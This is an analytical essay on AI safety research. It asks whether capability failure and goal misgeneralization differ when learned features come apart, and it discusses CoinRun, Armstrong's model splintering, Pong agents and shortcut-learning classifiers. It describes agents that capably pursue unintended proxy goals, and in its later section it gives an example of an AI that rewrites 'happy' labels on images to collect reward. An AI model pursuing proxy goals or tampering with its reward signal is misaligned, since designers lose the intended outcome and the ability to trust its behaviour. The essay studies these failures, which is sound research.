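# Whether capability failure and goal misgeneralization remain distinct when learned features come apart

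## Capability failures, goal failures and features that come apart

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system in an unfamiliar situation keeps the skills it learned in training but uses them for an end its designers did not intend. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system loses its skill in the new situation and does nothing useful. The distinction comes from work on AI safety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) find an early form of it in Paul Christiano's 2018 separation of "benign" failures, where a system stops acting capably, from "malign" ones, where it acts capably towards the wrong objective.

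Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. At each step the system, called the agent, observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a numerical reward scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training repeatedly adjusts its settings so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The designers choose the reward, but they don't write the policy by hand or specify a goal in it. Training finds a policy that collects a lot of reward, and the designers learn what else that policy does only by running it somewhere new.

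### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the game from screen pixels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it.

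The researchers then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end, occasionally hitting the coin on the way. To account for these accidental hits, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignored the coin would hit it. Their agents hit it more often than that, so the coin probably still had a small influence on their behavior.

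Moving the coin is an example of distribution shift, a change between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets later. The distribution is the range of possible levels and how often each kind appears, and it can differ between training and test. A small change to training can reduce the effect of a shift. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably at test.

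In the slides that accompany the paper, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure in the same game by changing the image contrast to corrupt the agent's observations. The level itself stays the same, so it can be one the agent would otherwise finish easily. In CoinRun, the paper counts a run as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

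An agent that dies at the first obstacle and an agent that clears every obstacle but misses the coin both earn 0, so nobody could tell from the score alone which failure had occurred. To tell them apart, someone would have to watch the run and have some idea of what the agent might be heading for.

### Two ways to fail

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing the intended goal, which the training reward expresses (here, getting the coin), with the behavioural goal, which the agent appears to optimize in the new setting. In goal misgeneralization, the agent earns low reward in the new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the intended goal. In a capability failure, the agent fails to do anything sensible.

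*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the source of the term, defines it for any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. The model behaves as though it were optimizing an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training. Requiring correct feedback excludes the older problem of a system optimizing a reward that its designers specified wrongly. In CoinRun, the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues don't claim that the system represents a goal internally or desires to reach it. The informal definition is still in use. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes an agent that performs competently but pursues unintended goals on unfamiliar inputs. There are also formal definitions, including one based on whether behaviour stays goal-directed and another based on whether a little retraining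 brings out the missing ability.

Shah and colleagues show that a single agent can have both a capability failure and a goal failure. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it isn't told. It gets a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. In another test, they left the view unchanged but replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward.

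An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1 in that game, while the agent that followed the wrong guide scored well below zero. This is the main reason to distinguish the two failures. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent causes harm only by accident.

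The ranking depends on the setting. In CoinRun both failures were equally bad, and in the sphere game the skilled agent did worse because the designers had put penalties in places that take skill to reach. A clumsy system in charge of heavy machinery could do great harm, while a capable one with a trivial wrong goal might do none. The argument does hold for the worst case, since some very bad outcomes require a long series of correct steps that an incompetent system is unlikely to complete by chance.

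### Proxies

Heading for the right-hand end is a proxy for getting the coin, meaning a goal that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise by dividing levels into two types. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β in deployment. They call this shift proxy-distinguishing, and it is most worrying when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the main CoinRun experiment, α was in effect 0 because running to the end always meant getting the coin. Scattering the coin in 2% of training levels raised α to at most 0.02, which already made a large difference.

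According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work after the distribution shift, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, so a lot depends on which goal is easier for a given network to learn. A proxy is often easier, either because it rests on simpler features or because it brings reward more often along the way. Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with human evolution, which selected for offspring but produced humans who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

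The match in training doesn't have to be perfect. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good habit. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

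It is hard to predict which of several matching features an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young, using different mazes and objects, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In their much larger study, they trained 108 agents to reach either one kind of object or two kinds in succession, and then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They used part of each agent's choices to fit a single score for every object. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had required such consistency. The mazes are deliberately simple, but the result gives some support to the term "behavioural goal", because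 a short description of an agent's preferences predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

### When a concept splinters

When the coin moves, "coin" and "right-hand end" no longer refer to the same place. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the more general term "model splintering" for this kind of change, which happens to human concepts as much as to neural networks.

Suppose that in some town the people of good family are also the ones who keep their word, answer insults and have their neighbours' respect. The word "honour" covers all of this, and nobody has to ask which part honour really is. Then these traits stop occurring together. A man of low birth keeps a promise that ruins his reputation, while another man breaks his promises and stays respected. The instruction to "increase people's honour", which once had a plain meaning, now has several that require different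 acts. Past usage cannot settle which meaning is right, because it developed when the traits occurred together.

In this vocabulary, a feature is a property by which a model describes situations, whether the model is a person's picture of the world or a network's. Splintering happens when features that always occurred together stop doing so, or a concept built on them splits, so that the old definitions no longer give a single answer. An extension is any way of applying the old feature, concept or reward in the wider setting. Honour as reputation and honour as integrity are both extensions of the town's notion of honour. Similarly, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" are both extensions of one training reward. Armstrong also has a formal model of the extension relation.

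Splintering can result from a change in the world, as when the coin in CoinRun is moved, or from a change in how someone describes it, as when physicists stopped treating all gases as a single ideal gas and gave each its own constants. CoinRun's designers could tell a coin from the end of a level before training, but the difference never affected the reward in their training levels.

"Feature splitting" refers to a different effect in sparse autoencoders, which are tools that list a network's internal features. When researchers ask for a longer list, a single entry for punctuation may split into separate entries for question marks, full stops and commas, an example from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). This can happen without any change in the network, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) attributes it at least partly to assumptions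 built into the tool.

### Observer-relative and arbitrary

The definitions of goal misgeneralization repeatedly use words like "appears" and "as though", so one might suspect that the wrong goal exists only in the observer's interpretation. In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) calls a feature of reality observer-independent if it exists regardless of us, like mass or the chemical bond, and observer-relative if it depends on us for its existence. A piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill only because people treat it as money, which no study of its chemistry would reveal. Yet anyone who takes the bill for a fifty is mistaken, so people can know observer-relative facts objectively, and in that sense such facts are not arbitrary.

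Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative. People say that the heart's function is to pump blood because they value survival. Given that purpose, we can measure whether a particular heart pumps well. "Failure" works in much the same way. An agent that runs past a coin has failed only relative to what its designers wanted, but once they have said what that was, anyone can check whether it got the coin.

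For AI systems, the dependence extends beyond the designers' wishes. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) asks when a system counts as an agent with a goal and when it is better described as a device that follows a fixed rule. The paper calls this question observer-relative because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently the observer can apply each kind of explanation. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, the mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. The verdict depends on choices made by whoever describes the system, such as which features and goals to consider, rather than on a whole community's acceptance, as money does. Observers who make the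 same choices and reason correctly from them will reach the same verdict, and the system's behaviour can still prove their predictions wrong.

Langosco and colleagues believe that capability failures and goal failures can be clearly distinguished in reinforcement learning. They suggest that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. They concede that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a system learns to label examples. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the distinction as a sensible abstraction "from a behavioral standpoint", but argues that a single repair can reduce both failures. For agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves, the repair is to correct false estimates of which targets they can reach. Better estimates require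 a better grasp of the agent's own abilities, and they also make the agent less likely to favour a bad target. The work did not set out to study the two failures separately, and a shared remedy does not prove a shared cause, but it does make the distinction look less secure in the agent's internal workings than in its behaviour.

Even the contrast failure in CoinRun might occur because a learned feature no longer matches what it matched in training. At the usual contrast, certain pixel patterns accompany obstacles. If the network relied on those patterns, changing the contrast would separate them from the obstacles, much as moving the coin separated it from the right-hand end. The CoinRun experiments do not establish that the agent fails this way, but the possibility puts the distinction between capability failure and goal misgeneralization in doubt. If both failures are unintended extensions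 of features, do they still differ, and does the difference lie in the system or in our description of it?

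## How one training reward comes to have several extensions

Comparing the two failures as unintended extensions requires a definition of an extension and a way to tell when a reward has more than one. Armstrong gives both in *Generalised models*, a sequence of posts about moving from one imperfect model to another. His "models" include scientific theories, people's everyday concepts and whatever a neural network has learned.

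### Models and refinements

A model in this sense has three parts, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, each with a name and a range of possible values. For example, temperature might range over the positive numbers. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. If E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments within E, then Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the actual environment is in E₁, given that it is in E₂.

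The ideal gas law fits this pattern. The features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and the environments are those near ordinary temperatures and pressures. Q is the law, so any three features determine the fourth.

A second model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covers and does at least as well by some chosen standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong expresses the first condition with a map, q, from environments in the new model to the corresponding ones in the old model. The map may apply to only part of E′, called E′₀, but every old environment must have at least one counterpart there. The second condition is that, for any two sets of old environments, the probabilities Q′ gives for their counterparts in the new model are at least as good as those Q gives for the original sets.

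The van der Waals equations for gases add a feature for the volume of the molecules themselves, which differs from one gas to another. "A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" then has many counterparts, including a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, and q drops the new feature. A refinement can also keep the old features and cover more environments, as when physicists extended Newton's mechanics from the Earth to the rest of the solar system.

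Real designers work with models that lack some features, and a goal stated in the old features doesn't specify how to treat a missing one. A Bayesian might object that this needs no separate account, because an ideal reasoner would start with every possible hypothesis and adjust the probabilities as evidence came in. Armstrong accepts that one can always redescribe a change of model that way afterwards. But such a reasoner would move from classical to quantum physics by the same kind of adjustment it makes after any observation, and its calculations would not show where the old concepts stopped fitting.

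### Rubes and bleggs

Let R be a reward stated in the old features. Armstrong calls a reward R′ on the new model a refactoring of R if

R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every e′ in E′₀.

The new reward must match the old reward wherever the old model defined one. Everywhere else it can take any value, so one training reward has several extensions.

Armstrong's main example, which he takes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a machine that has to recognize two kinds of object. A rube is a smooth red cube that stays dark at night, and a blegg is a furred blue egg that glows. A human supervisor labels the rubes by colour alone, and the reward is the number of rubes. The machine detects all four properties. In a training batch of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs, counting the red things, the cubes, the smooth things or the dark things gives the same reward of 60. One machine could go by colour and texture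 and another by shape and glow, and they would still agree about every object in training.

Mixtures of the four counts also work. If the counts have weights a, b, c and d, the training batch scores 60 × (a + b + c + d), which is correct whenever the weights add up to 1. Training therefore gives one equation for four unknowns. More data of the same kind would not narrow down the weights, since each new rube or blegg only repeats that equation.

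Suppose the next batch has 40 red cubes, 10 red eggs, 30 blue cubes and 20 blue eggs, and that all the cubes are smooth and dark while all the eggs are furred and glow. The table gives the reward per object under four refactorings. The last is an odd one that Armstrong constructed: cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red.

| Object | Number | Count red | Count cubes | Equal mixture | Odd reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
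| Red cube | 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red egg | 10 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Blue cube | 30 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Blue egg | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for the batch | 100 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 90 |

Counting red things gives 50, counting cubes gives 70, and an equal mixture of the two gives 60. Counting only red cubes would give 40, and counting everything that is red, a cube, or both would give 80. A mixture with weight w on red and 1 − w on cubes gives 70 − 20w, which can be any number because nothing in training keeps w between 0 and 1.

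The differences also change which actions are best. Swapping the 10 red eggs for 10 more blue cubes would lose 10 points under "count red", gain 10 under "count cubes" and make no difference under the equal mixture.

The odd reward fits training perfectly. A rube gets 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, and a blegg gets 0. But it gives colour the wrong sign, and colour is the only property the supervisor looked at. A blue, smooth, dark cube gets 1 + ½ + ½ − 0 = 2, so an agent maximizing this reward could double what it gets for each rube by painting it blue.

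The wrong sign might not show even after training. Armstrong considers a case where the machine can see only an object's colour. If its probabilities still come from training, it will infer that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube and correctly value it at 1. But if it learns how common each object is in the new batch, it will prefer blue objects, because the 50 blue ones are worth 1.2 on average (30 cubes at 2 and 20 eggs at 0) and the 50 red ones only 0.6 (40 cubes at 1 and 10 eggs at −1). Learning more about the world makes its choices worse by the supervisor's standard, although the reward it maximizes hasn't changed.

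### Natural extensions and "grue"

Adding features doesn't always make the extensions disagree. If every red thing in the new environment is still a smooth, dark cube and every blue thing is still a furred, glowing egg, "count red" and "count cubes" agree, however many properties the machine can detect. But a single furred red cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs makes "count red" and "count smooth" differ.

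Even an ordinary new rube is enough to produce conflicting extensions. The reward "count red things, except for that one" gives the right answer for every object in training, because the new rube wasn't there, so it is a refactoring. But it disagrees with "count red" about the new rube. Someone could construct a similar exception for the original training objects a few seconds later. Under the definition so far, then, practically any reward has conflicting extensions as soon as anything happens after training.

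The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty about prediction. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those dug up after the date will be blue. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. But a person who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need the date to define "green", so which word is simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with.

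Armstrong deals with this by considering only natural refactorings. A natural refactoring must approximately match the old reward where the old model applied. It must also be simple to define in terms of the new features and the old reward, and the new features must themselves have simple definitions. A reward splinters when it has several natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance. "Count red" and "count cubes" are both natural, while "count red things, except for that one" presumably isn't.

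Armstrong admits that much depends on what "simple" and "approximately" mean. Simplicity might be measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, but that length depends on the features available. A reward for keeping a room near its usual temperature is shorter to state if the model has a feature for "divergence from standard temperature" than if it has only "temperature". The amount of error that "approximately" allows determines whether one furred red cube in a trillion objects is enough to splinter the reward. He therefore suggests speaking of degrees of naturalness and splintering.

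He later proposed a way to put numbers on these. A candidate reward r gets a fit of f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from the training reward R on the labelled data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest expected score that the agent could reach by maximizing r. The degree of splintering is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term adds up the best scores when the agent pursues each candidate separately, and the second is the best score when it pursues them all together. Suppose "count red" and "count cubes" each have a fit of ½ and no other candidate matters. If the agent can make 100 red cubes, both terms are 100, and the difference is 0. If it has to choose between 100 red eggs and 100 blue cubes, the first term is still 100, but the best combined score is 50, so the difference is 50. By this measure, the same two candidates can conflict badly or not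 at all, depending on what the agent can do.

In a more compact version of Armstrong's definition, a reward splinters when it has no unique natural refactoring, either because it has several or because it has none. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong gives historical examples of all the possibilities. Energy still had a recognizable successor after physicists adopted relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot or cold. The air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real successor.

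Filan tested the appeal to naturalness with an example similar to "grue". Suppose a person wants a high bank balance. One extension is that they always will. Another is that they want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Armstrong agreed that models splinter constantly in this sense and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing, but he would ignore a sudden reversal unless there was evidence for it. Someone who meant to get rid of their money on a certain day would probably have shown signs in what they said or did.

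That policy is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about what counts as a sign, and Armstrong concedes that people make this judgement using their own sense of relevance. Exceptions that look arbitrary are sometimes correct. One reader of his proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The manager wants "Sort every rube except that one", which has the same form as the gerrymandered reward above. A model could state the exception simply if it had the feature "on display". Otherwise it would have to single out the object by some arbitrary means, and a preference for simple rewards would then favour the wrong extension.

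*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) supports the view that data alone cannot settle the matter. It shows mathematically that two statistical models can agree on every attribute observed so far and still disagree on others, unless some structural assumption ties the unobserved attributes to the observed ones. In one class of models where the observed attributes vary in only some directions, the data determine the underlying concept only along those directions, up to a change of scale and origin. The rube example is similar. Training contrasted only complete rubes with complete bleggs, so it fixed only the sum of the four weights.

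### Two routes to the same model

Even if someone prefers natural extensions, the result can depend on the order in which they enrich the description. Armstrong shows this with two choices of features (colour alone, or colour and shape) and two environments. All red things are cubes in the training environment, while colour and shape vary independently in the general one. The starting model describes the training environment by colour alone, and its reward is "count red".

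Suppose a designer first widens the environment and keeps the colour-only description. The natural extension is still "count red", because colour is the only feature in the description. The designer then adds shape to the description. By then the reward is already defined for every object in the general environment, including red eggs, and any refactoring must preserve those values. The result is again "count red", and neither step is ambiguous.

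Now suppose the designer goes straight from the starting model to the one with both features and the general environment. Only objects that resemble the training objects have an old answer, and these are all red cubes or blue eggs. "Count red" and "count cubes" are both simple and both match those answers, but they disagree about red eggs, so the reward has splintered. The same split occurs if the designer adds shape during training and then widens the environment, but only at the second step.

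Ordinary refactoring is transitive, so "count red" remains a valid extension of the original reward by every route, but being the only natural extension is not transitive. For the batch of 100 objects, the first route gives a definite answer of 50, while the direct route allows both 50 and 70. If the supervisor had described the training objects by shape, the first route would have given 70 just as definitely. Nothing in training favoured either answer. The first route removed the ambiguity by leaving shape out of the description when shape began to matter.

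Armstrong therefore recommends comparing a new model directly with the model of the training environment, rather than with an extension chosen in between. This is good advice, but the comparison can reveal only the rival extensions that the new model's richer vocabulary can express. The order and vocabulary of the description still affect the answer, and so affect how much of a "wrong goal" verdict comes from the observer.

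One of Armstrong's image experiments shows how many ways there can be to divide an image into features. Each image had one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones, and the task was to label it "zero" or "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview that there are hundreds, because any one curve of either digit is enough to get the label right. New unlabeled images can show which features are worth separating. If many have a zero above a one, the useful features are the top and bottom digits. If the left half of a digit varies independently of the right half, the useful features are different. The system needs examples in which the features vary independently, but it doesn't have to list every possible extension in advance.

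### New inputs and new features

In the comments on Armstrong's original post, Koen Holtman, who wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), objected that the theory treats two different events as one. Suppose that a classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs learns to tell them apart by colour, then misclassifies a white cat. Its features and probabilities are the same as before, and only the pictures have changed. Holtman suggested that splintering is something a learning system does to itself when it revises its features, whereas meeting unfamiliar inputs is something that happens to it. Alternatively, he said, splintering could remain a single concept with two causes.

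Armstrong asked why it was important to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from harmful revisions, since lessons about one might carry over to the other. Holtman replied that the difference matters for prevention. He said designers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by improving the agent's surroundings or helping it detect that it has left the training distribution, but would have to change the learning system itself to prevent harmful revisions. He agreed that the remedies might be much the same once things had gone wrong, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what an agent could do for itself without anyone switching it off. In the later AXRP interview, he placed both kinds of change on a continuum from a car in a new colour to a change in the basic concepts of physics.

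The example with colour and shape supports Armstrong's point that splintering doesn't require a system to revise its own features. When the designer added shape during training and then widened the environment, the split came at the second step, when new objects arrived and the features stayed the same. Holtman's white cat is a case of the same kind. Adding shape caused no split by itself, whether the designer did it before or after widening the environment. New features can cause a split in other cases, as when special relativity splintered the Newtonian idea of total rest mass.

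Holtman is still right that his classifier hasn't refined anything. The people who can tell a cat's colour from its shape have the richer model, so they can see two extensions where the classifier applies one. The same is true of a CoinRun agent whose network stays fixed while the researchers move the coin. Holtman also noted that the boundary is partly a matter of convention. In most deep networks the feature set never changes, and all learning takes place in the probabilities, Q. One can describe any other system the same way by assigning all its changes to Q.

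To prevent splintering, Holtman would state the reward only in features that remain after every refinement, namely the agent's sensor readings and its commands to the devices it controls. This keeps the reward well defined, but a sensor reading can stop indicating what the designers wanted it to indicate. If the machine's colour detector sticks on "red", the count of red readings goes up even if the number of rubes does not.

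A similar ambiguity can arise with commands. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, which may include the agent's own computer. The model could link the agent's motors to the action under consideration, which is correct, or to the output it predicts from the computer. A large enough record of observations usually leads to the correct link, especially if the agent has sometimes acted at random. Random actions plausibly help in the same way as a few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, by separating two things that would otherwise always occur together.

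*“Generalised” models*, Armstrong's slides on a later version of the theory, replaces the map q with a relation, so that an environment in either the old or the new model can have several counterparts in the other. For consistency, no set of environments may be more probable than the set of all its counterparts in the other model. Armstrong says this version handles changes of environment well but doesn't properly integrate features or improvements to Q. It therefore deals better with Holtman's new inputs than with the revisions that Holtman regarded as true splintering.

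The definitions also apply to a single feature, which splinters if a reward that is 1 when the feature has a given value and 0 otherwise splinters. Armstrong's idea therefore applies to the features that skills depend on as well as to goals. But he told Filan that the formalism might be too general and that he didn't yet know whether it was useful except as an aid to thinking. If it can describe almost any change of model, it can describe a lost skill too, so a description that fits is weak evidence that splintering caused the loss.

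## The argument that failures of skill have the same cause

Armstrong's definitions can describe a lost skill as easily as a wrong goal. It takes several more steps to conclude that the two failures are really one:

1. A skill depends on features of the situation, and some of those features occur together in training.
2. A distribution shift separates them.
3. Training was compatible with several ways of extending the skill to the new setting. The system follows one, and its designers intended another.
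4. Goals also depend on features that occur together in training, and they go wrong in the same way when a shift separates those features.
5. Capability failure and goal misgeneralization therefore have the same cause.
6. Failures with the same cause are failures of the same kind.
7. Capability failure and goal misgeneralization are therefore one kind of failure.

Much of this argument comes from Armstrong. His definitions of splintering cover whole models as well as rewards and single features, and a model splinters if at least one of its features does. In 2023 he wrote that goal misgeneralization happens when the concepts an AI relies on start to splinter, and that at this level many alignment problems "merge into each other".

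But the problems he had in mind were all about goals, such as wishes that leave out most of what a person cares about, and measures that stop tracking what people want once a system optimizes for them. Applying the idea to skills, and concluding that the two failures are of one kind, is a reconstruction.

Armstrong might well reject the conclusion. In the AXRP interview he describes a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in an AI's model of the world, and warns that goals defined in the old model will then go badly wrong. His example is an AI that gets its reward from images labelled "happy" or "sad". At first the written word always matches the expression on the face. Then the AI learns to change the text, and produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. The goal splinters because the AI became more skilled, and it is hard to describe this without treating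 skills and goals as different things. He also calls value extrapolation a subset of concept extrapolation, which still allows it to have features of its own.

### Returning a ball by watching the opponent

The best evidence that skills depend on coincidences in training comes from Pong, an Atari game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames in which an agent played at random. Trained agents beat this opponent easily, but when researchers hid the opponent, a trained agent could no longer return the ball.

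According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), such agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. A change in the opponent would not affect an agent that relied on the ball's own position and speed. Training did little to favour this method over using the paddle, because the two almost always gave the same answer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the same point about goals, noting that a non-distinguishing level never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally.

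The dependence is hard to spot. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, point out that importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision, pick out the ball and both paddles, which would suggest that the agent was playing properly. The researchers had to alter the game to reveal the dependence, for example by freezing the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent.

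The researchers then tested a range of agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most of the variations made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stopped all the cars. Every type of agent did worse on the variations overall, although one type kept an average score above the human expert level. They also had 128 people play 15 of the games, and the people adapted far better.

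They chose easier games because a lower score on a harder game might only show that the game was harder. That possibility is a problem for the argument, because if someone speeds up the ball until no paddle can reach it in time, the agent will miss even if none of its learned features have separated. The Pong results support the claim that many failures of skill come from separated features, but they don't show that all of them do. The argument could therefore show at most that some capability failures are the same kind of thing as goal misgeneralization.

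The researchers' terms don't clearly separate failures of skill from goal misgeneralization. Blüml and colleagues call these policies "misaligned", and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares the Pong result with CoinRun, even though an agent that can't return a ball in Pong has lost its skill by any ordinary standard.

### Two readings of CoinRun

CoinRun, the standard example of a wrong goal, can also be read as a failure of skill. On the usual reading, the agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end, and it does. On the other reading, its goal is to get the coin, but it fails to recognize one that isn't next to the wall, so it heads for the place where coins have always been. Langosco and colleagues give this second reading in their introduction, where they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere" and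 so competently goes to the wrong position. They offer this as a case of goal misgeneralization, although recognizing a coin is a skill.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and added a test in which the coin was invisible. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, an agent trained with the coin always at the end scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin. They infer that the agent hits the coin by accident on its way to the end, and doesn't steer towards it. (In the original experiment, the coin probably still had a small influence.)

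This is good evidence that the coin has little effect on where the agent goes, but it doesn't show why. Hiding a coin in the middle of a level would make no difference if the agent's goal didn't involve coins, or if the agent couldn't recognize a coin there. Either explanation fits the result that Shah and colleagues found.

A measurement from inside the network gives slightly better evidence. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers compared its estimates for images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. If the network recognized coins only beside the wall, we would expect a higher estimate for a wall with a coin than for a bare wall. So the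 result is some evidence against that version of the recognition reading, at least for the critic.

One could defend the reading by saying that the network wants the coin and mistakes the wall itself for it. This predicts the same behaviour in every level as saying that the network wants to reach the wall, so it's no longer clear what the disagreement is about. Armstrong has argued more generally that behaviour doesn't reveal values without further assumptions.

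One could also look at what information reaches the part of the network that chooses actions. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, divide an agent into an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a decision policy, which acts on those features. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's actual score, and they split it in two:

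- Recognition regret = the best possible score − the best score that any decision policy could get with this encoder.
- Decision regret = the best score that any decision policy could get with this encoder − the agent's actual score.

In one of the researchers' worked examples, the best possible score is 4.263. An encoder that guesses at random 10% of the time lowers the best achievable score to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the score falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312. For a real network, the researchers estimate the best score achievable with its encoder by freezing the encoder and retraining only the decision policy.

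Someone could run the same test on a CoinRun agent by freezing its encoder and retraining its decision policy on levels with scattered coins. If the retrained policy reached the coins, the encoder must have been passing on enough information to find them, and the original policy wasn't using it. That would favour the usual reading. If retraining failed, the encoder was probably discarding that information. But this would not show that the agent's goal was the coin, because a network that only needed to find the wall might discard it too.

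The result also depends on where the researcher splits the network. An encoder that passed on the whole image would have no recognition regret, and the "decision" part would have to recognize the coin. Decision regret isn't the same as a wrong goal, since random actions produce it too. The test is still worth doing because it could provide evidence that watching the agent would not.

### Snow and rulers

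Image classifiers provide the best evidence for the argument. In one well-known experiment, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and deliberately chose only wolf pictures with snow in them. The classifier labeled an image "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" whenever there wasn't. Another classifier, for skin cancer, was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture contained a ruler. A third, for chest X-rays, diagnosed pneumonia more often in images from hospitals with sicker patients.

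Shah and colleagues suggest that all of these can be interpreted as goal misgeneralization. On this reading, the wolf classifier's intended goal was to detect wolves, but its actual goal is to detect snow. Similarly, the skin classifier detects rulers and the X-ray classifier detects the hospital. But one could just as well say that the wolf classifier lacks a skill, because it can't recognize a wolf on grass. Both descriptions match the classifier's answer to every picture.

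Langosco and colleagues find the distinction harder to draw in supervised learning, where there is less separate evidence of skill. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin still has to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so its skill can be judged apart from whether it gets the coin. A classifier only attaches labels, which leaves little else to judge its skill by. For each of their examples, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability as "image feature detection", which is so broad that a classifier would keep it through almost any failure short of random answers.

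The same redescription works for some failures in games. "Keep level with the opponent's paddle" is a possible goal for the Pong agent. Shah and colleagues require that the model in each of their own examples do nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. If the opponent freezes and the agent's paddle moves exactly level with it, the agent does very well at matching the opponent, and one could call this a wrong goal. If the researchers hide the opponent, the agent has nothing to match and can no longer play. The same dependence on the opponent's paddle would then count as a wrong goal in one test and a lost skill in the other.

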